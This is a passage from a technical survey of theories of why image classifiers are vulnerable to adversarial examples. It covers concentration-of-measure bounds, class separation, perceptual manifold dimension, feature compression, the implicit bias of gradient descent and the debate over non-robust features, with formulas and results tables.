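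Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, dropped the generator and assumed only that pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and that each class has a bounded density. The bound, U, is the density of the class at its most concentrated point, compared with images of pure random noise. They also assume that the classifier assigns the class to no more than half of all possible inputs. For the ℓ2 norm, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, restate the result as follows. With probability at least

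1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε),

a random image from the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within ε.

For a class spread evenly over every possible input, U is 1, and more than 99% of images have an error within a distance of 1. But at CIFAR-10's standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the formula gives a probability above zero only if U is less than about 6.9, and real classes are far more concentrated than that. If just ten of the 3,072 values always fell in the upper half of their range, U would be at least 1,024, and neighbouring pixels in photographs constrain each other far more than this. The same formula applies to the ℓ∞ norm, but at 8/255 it gives no guarantee even when U is 1. Shafahi and colleagues derive a tighter version for classes to which the classifier assigns only a small part of the space, but this version also requires a bounded density.

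Shafahi's group then tested whether the number of dimensions matters by itself. They enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels, which raises the dimension without changing the task. They proved that the best achievable ℓ2 robustness grows in exact proportion to the norm of the image. Ordinary networks nevertheless became easier to fool on the larger digits, which must be a fault of training. Networks were also far more vulnerable on CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 dimensions, than on digits enlarged to 3,136 dimensions. The group attributes this difference to the greater complexity of CIFAR-10's images.

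### Whether photographs fill enough of the space

The theorems assume that the data are spread out, but robustness requires data concentrated in a small volume. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, prove that if a classifier has an error rate of at most δ under ℓ2 attacks of size ε, then at least one class must have a share 1 − δ of its images in a region whose volume is at most C·exp(−nε), for some constant C. They also call this property of the data concentration, but it is different from concentration of measure.

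The proof starts with the region of inputs that a classifier assigns to one class. An image in that region is safe only if it lies at least ε from the edge, and in high dimensions almost all of a region's volume is near its edge. For example, if the region is a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions and ε is 0.01, all the safe images must fit into an inner ball with about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the region's volume.

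Small volume alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues show that one does exist if the classes occupy small regions that, with a few exceptions, stay more than 2ε apart. In their example, one class lies within 0.1 of a chosen point on a sphere, growing denser towards that point, and the other is spread over the rest of the surface. Shafahi's theorem does not guarantee adversarial examples here, because the density has no upper bound. A flat boundary separates the two classes robustly. The result proves only that a robust classifier exists, and finding it may take more data, a larger network or more computation than ordinary training uses.

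Low-dimensional data can even make the training problem worse. If images vary in only a few directions, the training data provide little information about how a network should respond in the others. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) proves for two-layer networks that a larger gap between the dimension of the input space and that of the data leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged but makes the network easier to fool in directions along which the data never vary.

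Experiments on real photographs are consistent with this. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank high-resolution images to several sizes, which changed the dimension but kept the content the same. At higher resolutions, each class occupied an exponentially smaller part of the input space, contrary to what the impossibility theorems assume, but the networks still became easier to attack. The researchers do not establish the cause. It may have more to do with how networks learn than with any limit on what a classifier could do. For example, networks may rely on only a few of the available features.

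A more direct approach is to estimate the limit from the images themselves. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a method that searches for error regions of a given size as far as possible from the rest of the data. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) makes the estimate for CIFAR-10 more realistic by considering only error regions that contain images people find hard to label, since good classifiers tend to get those images wrong.

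Gilmer's group did a simple version of this for handwritten digits. They constructed an imaginary error region that contained 1% of the digits but was an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 away. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away. The geometry of the digits therefore allows about five times as much robustness at a similar error rate. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, considers whether the sphere theorem explains practical adversarial examples and concludes "likely not by itself".

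### How far apart the classes are

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest one with a different label. If two images from different classes were less than 2ε apart, an attacker who could change each pixel by up to ε could turn both into the same image, and no classifier could label that image correctly in both cases.

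| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The smallest distances are all more than 2ε, although Yang's group first had to remove a few duplicated or very noisy images from the last two datasets.

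They then prove that if classes are separated, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust. Suppose every two classes are at least 2r apart, and a classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. An image starts at distance zero from its own class, so moving it by less than r leaves it less than r from that class and more than r from every other. The classifier therefore still assigns it to the correct class.

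Building this classifier requires knowing every possible image in each class, which nobody does. The measurements are also weaker evidence than they appear, because random samples in high dimensions are almost always far apart. When Gilmer's group drew 10,000 random points from a single sphere in 500 dimensions, the closest two were 1.25 apart, even though the sphere has no gaps. Large distances between sampled images therefore don't prove a gap between the classes themselves. Yang and colleagues accept that the classes might come close somewhere, but expect images there to be too rare to appear in a test set.

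Human vision provides better evidence. The choice of 8/255 as the budget assumes that changes of that size don't change a picture's true class. If this is true, a rule that gives every picture its true label is both accurate and robust at that budget, so high-dimensional space can't make adversarial examples unavoidable. It may still help explain why the networks we train have so many.

### Perceptual manifolds

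Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, consider the dimension of a network's perceptual manifold for a class rather than the dimension of the data. They define this manifold as the set of all inputs to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9.

To sample this set, they start with an image of uniform random noise and follow the gradient that raises the probability of the class, keeping pixel values in the permitted range, until the probability passes 0.9. They repeat this from many noise images and estimate the dimension of the resulting samples in two ways. The first, the participation ratio, measures how evenly the samples vary across directions. It equals (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction, and ranges from 1 if all the variation is in one direction to 3,072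 if it is equal in all of them. The second method compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours to estimate how many independent directions a point can move in without leaving the set, but it gives only a lower bound when the true number is large.

The ordinary CIFAR-10 network with no robust accuracy had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for photographs of a class. The neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. The paper's headline comparison of 3,060 with 20 takes one figure from each measure. An ordinary ImageNet network had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs.

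Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set extending in nearly every direction must pass close to every image, including images of other classes. They illustrate this with an ellipsoid of dimension d in a space of dimension D. If R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii, the expected squared distance from a random point is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

The first term comes from the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Each adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The second term is the distance that remains in the ellipsoid's own directions if the point falls outside it. In the simulation for CIFAR-10, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. A squared distance of 50 is still a distance of about 7, four times what a budget of 8/255 permits. The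 ellipsoid model therefore shows why dimension could matter, but it doesn't explain why invisible changes are enough to fool a classifier.

They found the same pattern in CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions by turning both into lists of numbers and comparing their directions. They defined the manifold as all images with a similarity of at least 0.6 to a caption. For captions such as "a photo of a bedroom", the participation ratio was above 135,000 out of 150,528. The manifold for a control caption of random letters had almost the same dimension, so we can infer little from this number about what CLIP has learned about bedrooms. The threshold is also odd, because real photographs typically have a similarity of only about 0.3 to a simple caption that describes them, so CLIP's manifold would exclude most of the photographs being compared with it.

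Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower-dimensional manifolds, and random noise had to move further along the gradient to reach them. The manifolds of the most robust networks still had participation ratios of about 250, far above those of photographs. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the deer, dog and horse manifolds had participation ratios between 80 and 140, and some of their samples looked like those animals. Samples from most of the other manifolds looked like noise.

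### What the dimension measures

This comparison defines the network's set as every input the network accepts with confidence, but limits the human set to photographs that someone took. People also accept a photograph of a cat with faint noise in every pixel. Once such pictures are included, the human set extends at least slightly in all 3,072 directions, so strictly speaking it has the same dimension as the input space.

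The addition would barely change the participation ratio. Suppose the pixel values in photographs of a class have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the participation ratio is 10. Adding independent random noise of up to 8/255 to every value would raise the ratio only to about 10.1, because the noise contributes so little variance. The objection therefore doesn't account for the large difference in participation ratio, but it does rule out the claim that robust networks need manifolds with as few dimensions as photographs. A network that is robust at 8/255 must accept the whole neighbourhood of an image, which has 3,072 dimensions, so the set of inputs it accepts has to be thin in most directions but must have some thickness in all of them.

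The estimated dimension may also depend on where the sampling starts. Uniform noise varies equally in every direction, so its participation ratio is close to 3,072. An ordinary network becomes confident after a very small change to the noise, so the samples are almost identical to the starting images, and a ratio near 3,060 is expected. If the procedure began with photographs of other classes, it would also stop almost immediately, and the ratio would presumably be close to that of photographs. Salvatore's group measured distances from both photographs and noise, and the two agreed closely across networks, but this doesn't show that the estimated dimension is independent of the starting point. The link between dimension and distance may also be partly automatic, since noise that has moved further will usually look less like noise.

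The correlation across networks also does not show that high dimension causes adversarial examples. One of the 18 networks had a robust accuracy of 43.21% while its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, so considerable robustness is possible without a low dimension. Adversarial training, the dominant defence, could also raise robust accuracy and reduce the dimension without either change causing the other. Testing the causal claim would require training a network to have a low participation ratio without using adversarial examples, and then attacking it. The designers of these 18 networks had not tried to reduce the dimension.

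## Do they arise because networks compress inputs into a few features?

The classes in ordinary image datasets seem far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist, but training doesn't produce one. One possible reason is feature compression, where networks use only a small part of the information that separates the classes. An attacker then has to alter only that part. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed version of this account in *Feature Compression Is the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*. A shorter version has a more cautious title, *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (2026).

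### Why compression could help an attacker

The idea goes back to *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2019), which models a classifier as reducing N input numbers to a much smaller number M and then choosing a class from those M numbers alone. A network for handwritten digits, for example, reduces 784 pixel values to ten scores. An attacker can fool such a classifier by giving an image the same M numbers as an image of another class, without turning it into an image of that class.

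If a classifier reduces N input dimensions to M by a random linear map, an attack has to cover only about √(M/N) of the distance to the other class. For 784 pixels reduced to ten scores, that is 11%. The map shrinks a random perturbation by the same factor, so the perturbation has to be nearly as long as the whole distance to have the same effect. Compression could therefore explain why networks tolerate heavy noise but fail on small, carefully chosen changes.

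A small M can't be enough to cause fragility, though, because every classifier, even a perfect one, reduces its input to a few scores. If a classifier has only two points to tell apart, it can be as robust as possible using a single number, the input's position along the line joining them. Robustness depends on which information the reduction keeps, and a random reduction keeps little of the direction that separates the classes. Gao's group tries to show that trained networks have the same fault.

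### A network that fits random points exactly

Their simplest theorem concerns d training points with d coordinates each, all drawn from a standard normal distribution. Every point is its own class. The network is linear, with one set of weights for each class, and it fits the data exactly, so training point i gets a score of 1 for class i and 0 for every other class.

When d = 10,000, each point is about 100 from the origin, and any two are about √20,000 ≈ 141 apart. A rule that assigns every input to the nearest training point makes no error until a perturbation covers half that distance, or about 71. No rule can guarantee more for two points this far apart.

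The exactly fitted network does much worse. The weights for a class must give zero on the 9,999 other points, so they are perpendicular to all of them, and in 10,000 dimensions only one direction meets that condition. The network classifies each point only by its component in that direction, which is the part that no combination of the other points can reproduce. That part has a root-mean-square length of 1, or 1% of the length of the point.

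The proof puts the training points in the columns of a matrix X and uses the QR decomposition to write X as a product QR. The columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length 1. The first lies along the first point, and each later one lies along the part of the next point that can't be made by combining the earlier directions. Each column of R gives one point's coordinates along these directions. If the last point is the attacker's target, its final coordinate, R_{d,d}, is the remainder.

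To make the network mistake this point for the one before it, the attacker changes only its last two coordinates. The final one goes to zero. The other goes from R_{d−1,d} to R_{d−1,d−1}, the value it has for the previous point. The score for the correct class then falls from 1 to 0, and the score for the previous point's class rises from 0 to 1. The perturbation e has length

‖e‖ = √( (R_{d−1,d−1} − R_{d−1,d})² + R_{d,d}² ).

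For random Gaussian points, R_{d−1,d−1} has a mean square of 2, and the other two have a mean square of 1 and an average of zero before taking R_{d,d}'s absolute value. All three are independent, so the mean square of ‖e‖ is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 and its root mean square is 2 for any d. Half of this perturbation is enough to make the two scores equal, so the network's tolerance is about 1, compared with 71 for the nearest-point rule. The nearest-point rule's tolerance grows in proportion to √d while the network's stays the same, which is the basis for the claim that a network can be only 1/√d as robust as the best classifier.

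### What exact fitting costs

The theorem's conclusion depends almost entirely on requiring exact scores. To classify a point correctly, a network only has to give the correct class the highest score. A linear network of the same size can do this if the weights for each class are that class's own training point divided by d. It gives each training point a score of about 1 for its own class and typically within about 0.01 of zero for any other, so it classifies all of them correctly. It also tolerates perturbations of about 71, like the nearest-point rule. Forcing the scores for other classes to be exactly zero reduces this tolerance by a factor of about 70.

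Gao and colleagues say they adopted the condition partly because it simplifies the analysis. Training usually minimises cross-entropy, which rewards a large difference between scores rather than exact zeros and ones.

The theorem also depends on having as many points as dimensions. With 5,000 random points in 10,000 dimensions, the remainder would have a length of about 71, and the exact fit with the smallest weights would tolerate a perturbation of about 50, which is not much worse than the nearest-point rule.

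Another of their theorems allows far more data, but only with a special structure. Each of 2^d points is made by adding or subtracting each of d random vectors, and the sign of the last vector determines the class. Points from different classes are at least a constant times √d apart. A linear network that scores one class exactly +1 and the other exactly −1 must ignore the other vectors, so it detects only the part of the last vector that is perpendicular to all the others. A perturbation with a root-mean-square length of 2 reverses its answer, again for any d.

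### From linear networks to photographs

Adding more linear layers makes no essential difference, because several linear layers in a row are equivalent to one. For non-linear networks, Gao's group compares two routes away from an image: the straight line to the nearest image of another class, at a distance L, and the path an attacker would take, which follows the gradient of the difference between the two classes' scores. If θ is the angle between the line and the gradient, a step along the line changes the score difference by only |cos θ| times as much as an equal step along the gradient. If the gradient has about the same length everywhere, the attacker can produce the same change by moving the image only about L·|cos θ|, so a small |cos θ| means strong compression.

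They tested this on synthetic data, handwritten digits and ImageNet. The table compares the length of the attack with the length the best classifier would supposedly tolerate.

| Experiment | Attack length as a share of the supposed optimum | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| Linear networks, 12 dimensions (average) | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Non-linear networks, 17 dimensions (averages for two classes) | 0.15 and 0.15 | 0.15 and 0.15 |
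| Handwritten digits, five images | 0.25 to 0.82 | 0.28 to 0.80 |
| ImageNet, four images | 0.06 to 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.08 |

The linear networks match the theory closely, but the set-up made a match more likely. The researchers multiplied every random vector except the one that determines the class by five. This leaves the prediction unchanged but strengthens the training pressure to ignore those vectors, as the theorem requires. They also averaged only the 18 of 50 runs in which the network classified all the training data correctly and its weights closely matched the theory.

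For the digits, they erased part of the upper stroke in pictures of a 7 until the network read a 1. They used half the distance between the original and altered pictures as the optimum. The predicted share was within 0.09 of the measured share for four images, but for the fifth the prediction was 0.35 and the measured share was 0.82. They searched for the smallest perturbation with the fast gradient sign method, which tends to find perturbations that are larger than necessary in ℓ2 distance, so the true shares could be lower.

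On ImageNet, they paired four photographs of English springers with the closest photographs of Afghan hounds. Half the distance within a pair, the supposed optimum, was between 80 and 99. The attacks had lengths of about 5.8, so the network failed after a change only 6% to 8% as large. The attack lengths were nearly identical for all four images, which suggests that the attack's settings determined them and that shorter attacks may exist.

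### How much of this applies to real images

The nearest-point rule is the best possible rule for isolated random points, but a poor model of image recognition. Most of the difference between a photograph of a springer and one of a hound comes from the background, the lighting and the dog's position. A good classifier should ignore these, so its gradient should be at a large angle to the line between the photographs, and a small cosine is not in itself a fault. Gao's group did not compare the cosines of fragile and robust networks on the same pairs of photographs, which would help to show whether compression causes the fragility.

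The assumption that the gradient has a constant length also fails on ImageNet. Of the 44 cosines listed for points between the photographs, 43 are smaller than 0.01, close to what a random direction would give. A calculation using only these angles would predict attacks less than 1% as long as the supposed optimum. The published predictions come close to the measurements only because they also include the gradient's length, which must be many times greater at some points between the photographs than at the original photograph.

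Even where the relation between angles and attack lengths holds, it mostly describes the geometry of fragility. Under this relation, a network is easy to attack when the direction it responds to most strongly is far from the direction that leads to another class, but this does not explain why training would produce such a network.

### Fragments of robust features

The best-known rival account attributes adversarial examples to non-robust features, patterns that predict the class on ordinary data but that a small perturbation can reverse. Gao and colleagues suggest that these may be fragments of robust features. In their structured data, the last random vector is a robust feature, because reversing it requires moving a point by about 2√d. The network uses only the small part of this vector that the other vectors can't reproduce, and that part is fragile. Removing that part from the data would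 damage the robust feature it belongs to.

This reinterpretation is plausible, but they have shown it only for synthetic data. They also conclude that fragility comes from the network, not the data, which seems too strong even for their own example, because the fragment is a real pattern in the data that predicts the class perfectly. The network contributes by relying on the fragment alone.

### Why training might prefer fragile solutions

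Gao's theorems assume a network that has already reached a fragile solution, but other researchers have proved that training can lead to one. When many sets of weights fit the training data, a training algorithm's tendency to reach particular ones is called its implicit bias. Most proofs concern gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

For networks with one hidden layer and a loss like the cross-entropy, earlier work had shown what gradient flow approaches once it classifies all the training data correctly. Its weights θ grow without limit, but their direction approaches a solution of

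minimise ½‖θ‖²  subject to  yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i,

or at least a point that meets the standard first-order conditions for one. Here yᵢ is the class, written as +1 or −1, and f(xᵢ) is the network's score. Training thus favours the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 in the right direction. In a linear classifier, small weights put the boundary far from the examples. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, show that with a hidden layer, small weights can do the opposite.

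They illustrate this with d examples, each on its own axis at a distance of √d from the origin, half in each class. The network has one hidden unit per example, and a unit outputs zero when its weighted sum is negative. With d = 10,000, consider two ways to set the weights:

- Each unit responds only to inputs more than halfway along its axis. A perturbation must then have a length of at least 50 to change the answer.
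- The weights are half as large and each unit's threshold is zero. Every example gets the same score as before, but the units for all the other examples are now exactly at their thresholds. A perturbation of length 2.8 can push all 5,000 units for the opposite class slightly above them. Each adds only 0.0004 to the evidence for that class, but together they add 2, which changes the score from +1 to −1.

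Minimising the size of the weights favours the fragile network. Vardi and colleagues then consider m nearly perpendicular training examples, with a reasonable share in each class. They prove that every network gradient flow can converge to has adversarial perturbations of length at most a constant times √(d/m). The same perturbation, with its sign reversed for the other class, works on every training example. It depends only on the training data, so it also transfers between all networks of this kind trained on the same examples.

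This happens at any width, meaning any number of hidden units. When the width is at least the number of training examples, a robust network of the same size exists, but training doesn't find it. The proof covers only attacks on the training examples, and only small datasets, of roughly √d examples if the points are random. In experiments with random points, however, the same kind of perturbation also worked on much larger datasets, and increasing the width from 100 to 8,000 hardly changed how large the perturbation had to be.

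### Merging many features into one

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to new examples and much larger training sets. The data form k clusters with nearly perpendicular centres, each √d from the origin, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. Gradient flow produces a network that classifies almost every new example correctly, but perturbations of order √(d/k) make it misclassify them. The width again makes no difference. At every width of at least k, there is also an accurate network that tolerates perturbations of √d/8.

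The robust network has one unit for each cluster, and only one unit is active near any given example. The trained network responds to changes in the directions of all k clusters, so an attacker can add up small changes in each. Although it responds to many directions, the trained network still compresses its input in Gao's sense, because it behaves much like a linear classifier that merges all the cluster centres into a single direction. The cosine between this direction and a line joining two clusters of opposite classes is about √(2/k), which is 0.2 for 50 clusters.

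In a similar setting, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Feature Averaging* that this merging happens after a finite amount of ordinary gradient descent. The weights of each hidden unit come to point along the average of the cluster centres in its class. When the researchers instead gave every cluster its own label, gradient descent learned the clusters separately, and the resulting two-class classifier tolerated perturbations of order √d. Finer labels don't guarantee this robustness, because the researchers also constructed a classifier that separated the clusters accurately but was still fragile.

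Averaging persisted in the simulations when the training set grew from 1,000 to 50,000 examples. But it depended on a small learning rate and small initial weights, so gradient descent doesn't inevitably produce it.

They also tested finer labels on real images. They split the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five, trained one ResNet-18 to identify the group and another to identify the class, and used both to decide which group an image belonged to. The network trained on ten classes was more accurate under attack, and a similar experiment with odd and even handwritten digits gave the same result. But ordinary CIFAR-10 networks already train on all ten classes and still lose essentially all their accuracy at the standard perturbation budget. Either the labels would have to be much finer to prevent this, or averaging is only part of the problem.

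### When the bias favours robustness

Implicit bias can also favour robust solutions, but training may take too long to reach them. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studies a network with two hidden units and two training points, at −1 and +1 on a line. The most robust boundary is at zero. The network can represent this boundary, and gradient descent moves towards it, but for almost every starting point the remaining distance shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(t), where t is the number of steps. Halving that distance means squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million. The researchers expect larger networks to be at least as slow, but their proof covers only this one.

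Compression inside the network may create weaknesses. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) studied networks whose structure makes them easy to compress, for example because their output depends mostly on a few units. They found that this structure can create a small number of highly sensitive directions in the representation, which attackers can exploit. The weaknesses persisted under adversarial training, which trains a network on newly attacked inputs at each step.

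The papers on implicit bias construct robust networks only for synthetic data, so they don't establish that a network of ordinary size could be robust on photographs but training fails to find it. They do prove that good accuracy, a wide network and well-separated classes are not enough to make gradient descent reach a robust solution. Changing the training data can change which solution it reaches. For logistic regression trained on attacked inputs, *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) proves that gradient descent is biased towards the direction with the largest margin under attack.

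## Do they come from real but fragile patterns in the data?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks are easy to fool partly because they learn their task well. Training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the class, whether or not people can see it. If some of these patterns are real but so faint that a small perturbation can reverse them, an accurate classifier will probably rely on them, and an attacker can fool it by reversing them.

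### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas's group give their definitions for two classes, written as y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of 1. It is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the class:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if this remains true after the worst permitted perturbation of every image:

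E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can make this second average negative, so that the feature points to the wrong class.

For example, suppose that in pictures of one class, half of the 3,072 pixel values tend to be two levels above average and the other half two levels below, in a fixed pattern, and that the other class has the reverse pattern. Nobody would notice this, but if the values otherwise vary independently with a standard deviation of 64 levels, a classifier that adds up the evidence from all of them is right about 96% of the time. An attacker who can change each value by eight levels can turn an average shift of two levels in one direction into six in the other, which makes the classifier almost always wrong.

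### Training on images rebuilt from robust features

To find out whether real images contain such features, Ilyas's group tried to remove them from CIFAR-10. They began with an adversarially trained network, which they assumed relied mainly on robust features. For each training image, they picked an unrelated training image and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent until the robust network's last hidden layer represented the two almost identically. They gave the adjusted image the label of the image it now matched. In principle, only features that the robust network uses connect the adjusted image to this label.

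They then trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way. As a control, they repeated the procedure using an ordinary network's features. The table gives accuracy on the original test images.

| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 budget 0.25 | ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, rebuilt from an ordinary network's features | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
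| Ordinary, rebuilt from a robust network's features | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Changing only the data made ordinary training produce a much more robust network. The control had no such effect, so the rebuilding procedure alone can't explain the result.

Later researchers found less robustness when they used stronger attacks and larger perturbations. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, used AutoAttack on networks trained on their own robust datasets and measured 18.93% accuracy under ℓ2 perturbations of up to 0.5 and 12.37% under ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found 42.2% accuracy at 3/255, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. At the standard 8/255, accuracy fell to 2.0%, while an adversarially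 trained network kept 61.6%. Training on rebuilt data therefore helps against very small perturbations but does not replace adversarial training.

### Training on images with the wrong labels

Ilyas's group also tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify ordinary images. They used PGD to alter each training image until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen class, limiting the change to an ℓ2 norm of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. They then labelled each altered image with its chosen class and trained a new network on these images. To a person, the altered images look the same as the originals, so the new labels look wrong.

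The experiment used two kinds of new labels. With random labels, the visible content of a picture doesn't predict its label. With shifted labels, each class gets the name of the next one on the list, so birds are labeled "cat" and cats are labeled "deer". The visible content then predicts the training labels perfectly, but a network that learns to call bird shapes "cat" will fail on ordinary test images.

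| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Restricted ImageNet groups 203 ImageNet classes into nine, and 118 of those classes are dog breeds, so always answering "dog" could score about 58%. Neither set of new labels would teach a network to always answer "dog", but the 64.4% is less impressive than a comparison with one-in-nine guessing suggests.

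With the shifted labels, the network learned the faint patterns even though a visible rule fitted the training data perfectly. It scored only 16.2% when the researchers marked its answers by the shifted rule. When they used a robust network to make the perturbations, the newly trained network mostly learned the visible rule, scoring 65.5% on the shifted labels and 5.8% on the correct ones.

Crawford and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with shifted ones. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) used random labels on five sets of medical images and found accuracy well above chance on all of them. On tissue images, for example, accuracy was 59.24%, compared with 11% for guessing.

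### Could the labels have leaked information?

When the labels are random, a network might still learn from robust features, a possibility Goh (2019) investigated in *Robust Feature Leakage*. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Assigning labels at random removes this correlation, but an attack towards "cat" may raise the feature by 0.1 and an attack towards "dog" may lower it by 0.1. The feature is then slightly correlated with the new labels, and a network could learn from it. Goh trained a linear classifier that could use only ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy with random labels but 6.81%, below chance, with shifted ones. The shifted-label experiment is therefore better evidence for non-robust features.

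Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations mattered. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and used it to label the CIFAR-10 training images. He then kept only the 18,768 images it had labelled wrongly, unaltered. A new network trained on these images and their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. In another experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing. A second network, trained only on these pictures and labels, classified 91.04% of real digits correctly. Wallace concludes that labels chosen by a trained network pass on what that network has learned.

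In Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues' *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Ilyas's group accept this description but point out that the new network can classify ordinary images only if what it inherits is useful for that task. This seems right. The experiment shows that ordinary attacks act on the same functions a network uses to classify unaltered images correctly. It gives weaker evidence about what those functions respond to in a photograph, since Wallace was able to use pictures of dresses to pass a digit classifier on to a new network.

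### A mismatch between the data and the norm

Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a simple case with two normally distributed classes. The classes have means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the data vary in each direction. The most accurate classifier takes the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which the data vary little, because a small difference there is strong evidence of an input's class.

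Suppose the data have two coordinates. The first has a mean of ±3, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 2. The second has a mean of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate is right 93.3% of the time, and an attacker must move a typical point by 3 to reach the boundary. Using both coordinates raises the accuracy to 99.4%, but the score becomes 0.75x₁ + 40x₂, and a move of 0.16 is enough to reach the boundary. The second coordinate is a useful but non-robust feature because it improves accuracy, but a change of 0.16, which is tiny in ordinary distance, is large compared with how much that coordinate varies.

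One of their theorems measures this mismatch. The attacker can make any change but pays a penalty, set by a constant C, for its size. The attack then raises the average loss by

Σᵢ [ (1 + 1/(Cσᵢ² − 1))² − 1 ],

where σᵢ² is the variance in direction i. In the example, with C = 500, the first coordinate adds about 0.001 to the loss and the second adds 24. For a fixed total variance, the sum is smallest when the data vary equally in every direction, which is when the data's own measure of distance matches the ℓ2 norm.

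The loss in this theorem measures how poorly an altered point fits its own class, and the attack pushes the point away from that class's mean rather than towards the other class. The theorem is therefore only indirectly about misclassification. Another theorem shows that adversarial training learns the correct means but overestimates the variance in directions where the data varies little, so the classifier gives those directions less weight.

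In this example, making a classifier more robust lowers its accuracy. Ilyas's group also describe similar data on which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust, but ordinary training still produces one that relies on the fragile feature. Their account is therefore compatible with the evidence that image classes are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist.

### Why the same example fools different networks

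Non-robust features could also explain transfer. If a faint pattern appears throughout a dataset, networks with different designs and training samples are likely to learn it. A perturbation that reverses the pattern will then fool all of them.

Ilyas's group tested this by training five architectures on images with shifted labels, which the group had altered to fool a ResNet-50. The architectures that scored higher on ordinary test images after this training were also easier to fool with the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. The explanation predicts this result, although five architectures is a small sample.

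### Adversarial examples that belong to one network

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples don't use shared patterns. He trained ten extra networks on CIFAR-10 and changed the attack so that it minimised

L(f, x, target class) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, true class).

The altered image must fool the network f while the ten others, f₁ to f₁₀, still classify it correctly. At 8/255, this attack succeeded on f 98.6% of the time. The images made a newly trained network give the target class only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD.

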